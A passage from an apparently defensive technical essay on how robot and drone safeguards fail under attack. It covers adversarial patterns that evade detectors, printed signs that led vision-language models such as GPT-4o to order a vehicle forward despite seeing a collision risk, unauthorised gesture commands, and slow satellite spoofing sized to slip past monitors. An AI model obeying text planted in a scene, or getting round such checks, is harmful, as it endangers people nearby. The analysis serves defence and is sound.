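| No umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not tested | 66.3% |
| Patterned umbrella | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Pattern redesigned to evade the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

Both checks look useful only when the attacker doesn't account for them. Attacks redesigned to evade them lost little of their strength. VOGUES still raised an alarm for the redesigned umbrella about half the time, but it did so more often for an ordinary umbrella, so no alarm threshold on that output would separate the two well. A designer should therefore test such a check against an attacker who knows how it works.

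The guarantee of Rober and colleagues' GUARDIAN filter doesn't apply to an attacker's pattern on an umbrella or a sticker, because the pattern can change the pixels it covers by far more than the filter's bound.

### Signs that a robot reads

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. If a robot uses one to choose its next action, an attacker may be able to use an ordinary sign instead of a special pattern, because the model can process the sign's text as an instruction.

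Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by another vehicle. The model had to choose between stopping and proceeding. They photographed the scene under different conditions, with and without a misleading printed sign, and counted how often the model chose to proceed:

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
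|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle could collide if it moved forward, then told it to proceed because the sign suggested that moving was safe. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

The scores come from photographs, so they measure commands, not collisions, and the tests included no limiter or monitor. A monitor that measures the distance ahead would have stopped the vehicle whatever the sign said. It would help less when the danger isn't an obstacle in the path. In a flight simulator, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until researchers put a sign on the other, and then it chose the one with debris in 92% of runs.

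Ignoring all signs would be a poor defence because some of them matter. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model wrongly turned right because of an advertisement, and wrongly drove past a "Road Closed" sign when the user had told it to drive forward. The paper's defence compares a sign's text with the rest of the scene. In a simulated emergency landing, it detected people on the roof that a sign recommended, classed the sign as misleading and chose another roof. This method needs visible evidence against the sign, which a picture of a false "Road Closed" sign on an empty road would not provide.

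### A valid gesture from the wrong person

If a bystander with no right to command a drone raises an open hand and the drone climbs, the confusion matrix counts the decision as a success because the classifier recognised the gesture correctly. A more accurate classifier would make the drone follow such unauthorised commands more reliably.

In *An Extended Study of the Applications of Using Gesture Control*, Carpenter, Omodara and colleagues (2023) used face recognition to unlock gesture control of a DJI Tello drone. They trained the network on 800 pictures of each of two people, and it recognised them with 79 to 93% accuracy. The results cover only those two faces, so they don't show how often a stranger could unlock the drone. They also argue that gestures are more secure than a remote control because there is no control signal to intercept. That seems doubtful for a Tello, which exchanges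 video and commands with a computer by radio.

Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026), in *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, keep checking the operator's face during the flight. Their program averages 20 images of the face into a numerical template and compares later images with it. The gate opens when the similarity reaches 0.55 and closes after three consecutive values below 0.45, so one blurred frame doesn't lock the operator out.

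On still images, the face network had an equal error rate of 0.32%. This is the error rate at the setting where it rejects the operator as often as it accepts someone else. Flying the drone made the result much worse:

| Condition | Operator wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| Still images, similarity threshold 0.18 | 0.32% |
| Drone's video in flight, same threshold | 7.3% |
| In flight, stricter threshold of 0.55, each frame alone | 35.1% |
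| In flight, complete gate | 19.3% |

The team chose the stricter threshold because accepting the wrong person gives that person control, while rejecting the right one only means the operator has to repeat the gesture. That reasoning works for "forward" but not for "stop", which the operator may not have time to repeat. A designer could let anyone stop the drone and require authorisation only for commands that move it.

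A larger gap is that the gate checks for the operator's face and a hand in the picture, but not whether they belong to the same person. While the operator is in view, the drone may obey a bystander's hand. Salih and colleagues state that the gate establishes that the operator is present, but not who gave the command. Software that traces the arm from the hand to the face might close the gap, though it would add another learned component that an attacker could try to fool.

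Burbano and colleagues note that authentication needs a known set of trusted people, such as the members of a household. A car on public roads has to obey some police officers and road workers, but it can't enrol every one it may meet, so even a perfect identity check would have no records to compare them with.

### False satellite signals

A geofence relies on the drone's measured position. An attacker can falsify that position by transmitting imitation satellite signals, because civilian signals carry no proof of their origin. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) reports field demonstrations in which an aircraft was captured and controlled this way.

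Suppose the drone is hovering in the middle of its field and false signals slowly shift its measured position to the west. The autopilot corrects the apparent drift by flying east. The measured position hardly changes, so the geofence does not detect the drone crossing the boundary.

Large shifts are easier to detect. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) simulates an attack in which false data moves a PX4 drone's estimated latitude by 0.0003 degrees every three seconds. That is about 11 m/s, so a check against the running example's speed cap of 5 m/s would flag it.

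A drone can also detect false satellite signals by comparing its satellite position with the movement its camera and motion sensors measure. The survey *Fast, Reliable, and Secure Drone Communication* (2021) describes a test on a DJI Phantom 4 in which such a comparison detected false signals in 250 ms. At 5 m/s, the drone flies 1.25 m in that time.

Slow shifts are harder to detect. In Park and Yoo's simulations, the false position moved by 2 to 20 cm per second, and the autopilot's built-in check for sudden jumps never triggered. A monitor that checked the autopilot's data for small persistent discrepancies detected all 20 attacks at each speed, with one false alarm in ten flights without an attack. But an alarm doesn't give the drone's true position, so flying home may no longer be safe.

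Comparing the positions of several drones doesn't help detect an attack that shifts them all equally, because the distances between them stay the same. One published detector that relies on those distances flagged only 1.7% of such attacks, below its 5% false alarm rate.

### How much an independent reference helps

The remedy is a second source of position that doesn't use satellites, such as a fixed radio beacon or a camera that recognises landmarks. Park and Yoo calculate how slow an attack must be to escape detection. Let the second source drift by up to γ per second. Over a watch of length T, the two positions can then differ by γT without any attack, so the alarm threshold has to be at least that large. The attacker starts at time t_s and shifts the satellite position at speed v. In the worst case, the second source drifts in the same direction and hides another γT. The alarm sounds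 only if

v·(T − t_s) − γT > γT, or v > 2γ / (1 − t_s/T)

For an attack that starts a quarter of the way through, this gives 2.67γ. The simulations gave 2.66γ plus about 1.3 cm/s, which Park and Yoo attribute to measurement noise.

The attacker can therefore hide a displacement of about 2γT. If a camera's estimate drifts by 1 cm per second, that comes to 12 m in a ten-minute flight, which is more than the 8.7 m margin of the fence in the running example. A fixed beacon doesn't drift, so the attacker can hide a displacement only within the noise.

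A swarm can also recover its true positions if some drones carry an independent position reference and all the drones measure their distances to each other. With satellite positions about 10 m off, the median error for drones without a reference of their own was 0.39 m. A simulated camera reference was accurate to about 6 cm within 4 m of its landmarks but diverged beyond that. Detection fell from 100% to 17% when the references failed together, even at a rate of 10%. All these results are from simulations, without radio equipment or real drones.

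### Forced stops

An attacker may only want the machine to stop. In July 2023 the protest group Safe Street Rebel disabled driverless cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The protest worked because the cars stayed still while there was an unexplained object on the bonnet, which is a sensible fallback.

The more readily a safeguard stops the machine, the more easily an attacker can trigger a stop. If a VOGUES alarm made a drone stop following its user, an ordinary umbrella would often be enough to stop it. A false satellite position that suddenly jumped outside the boundary could trigger the geofence. The drone would lose some time if it responded by hovering, but it would fall if it responded by cutting its motors. Requiring a second position source to agree before cutting the power prevents this fall, but a drone that has really left its area may then keep flying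 if the second source has failed.

Hovering or slowing gently limits what an attacker gains from most forced stops. If a drone obeys anyone's "stop" gesture, a prankster can halt it, but that is usually better than the drone ignoring a warning from someone it is about to hit.

### Which assumptions survive

The table assumes an attacker who can deceive the sensors but can't change the machine's software.

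| Safeguard | What it assumes | Does the assumption survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration limits | The limiter's code works | Yes |
| Distance bound from a speed limit | Something ends the error soon | No, unless the total distance also has a cap |
| Confidence threshold | Wrong outputs have low confidence | No |
| Vote or dwell time | Errors are short | No |
| Face check | The visible hand belongs to the recognised face | Only if software links the two |
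| Geofence | The position error stays within its allowance | Only with an independent position source |
| Distance monitor | Its sensor works when the classifier fails | Yes, if the attacker has deceived only the camera |
| Fallback stop | Stopping here does little harm | Not always, since the attacker may choose the place |
| Verified bound on a network's output | Each pixel changes by less than a set amount | Not against signs and printed patterns |
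| Bound from calibration data | New inputs resemble the calibration data | No |
| Estimated rate of harm | Errors are as frequent in use as in tests | No |
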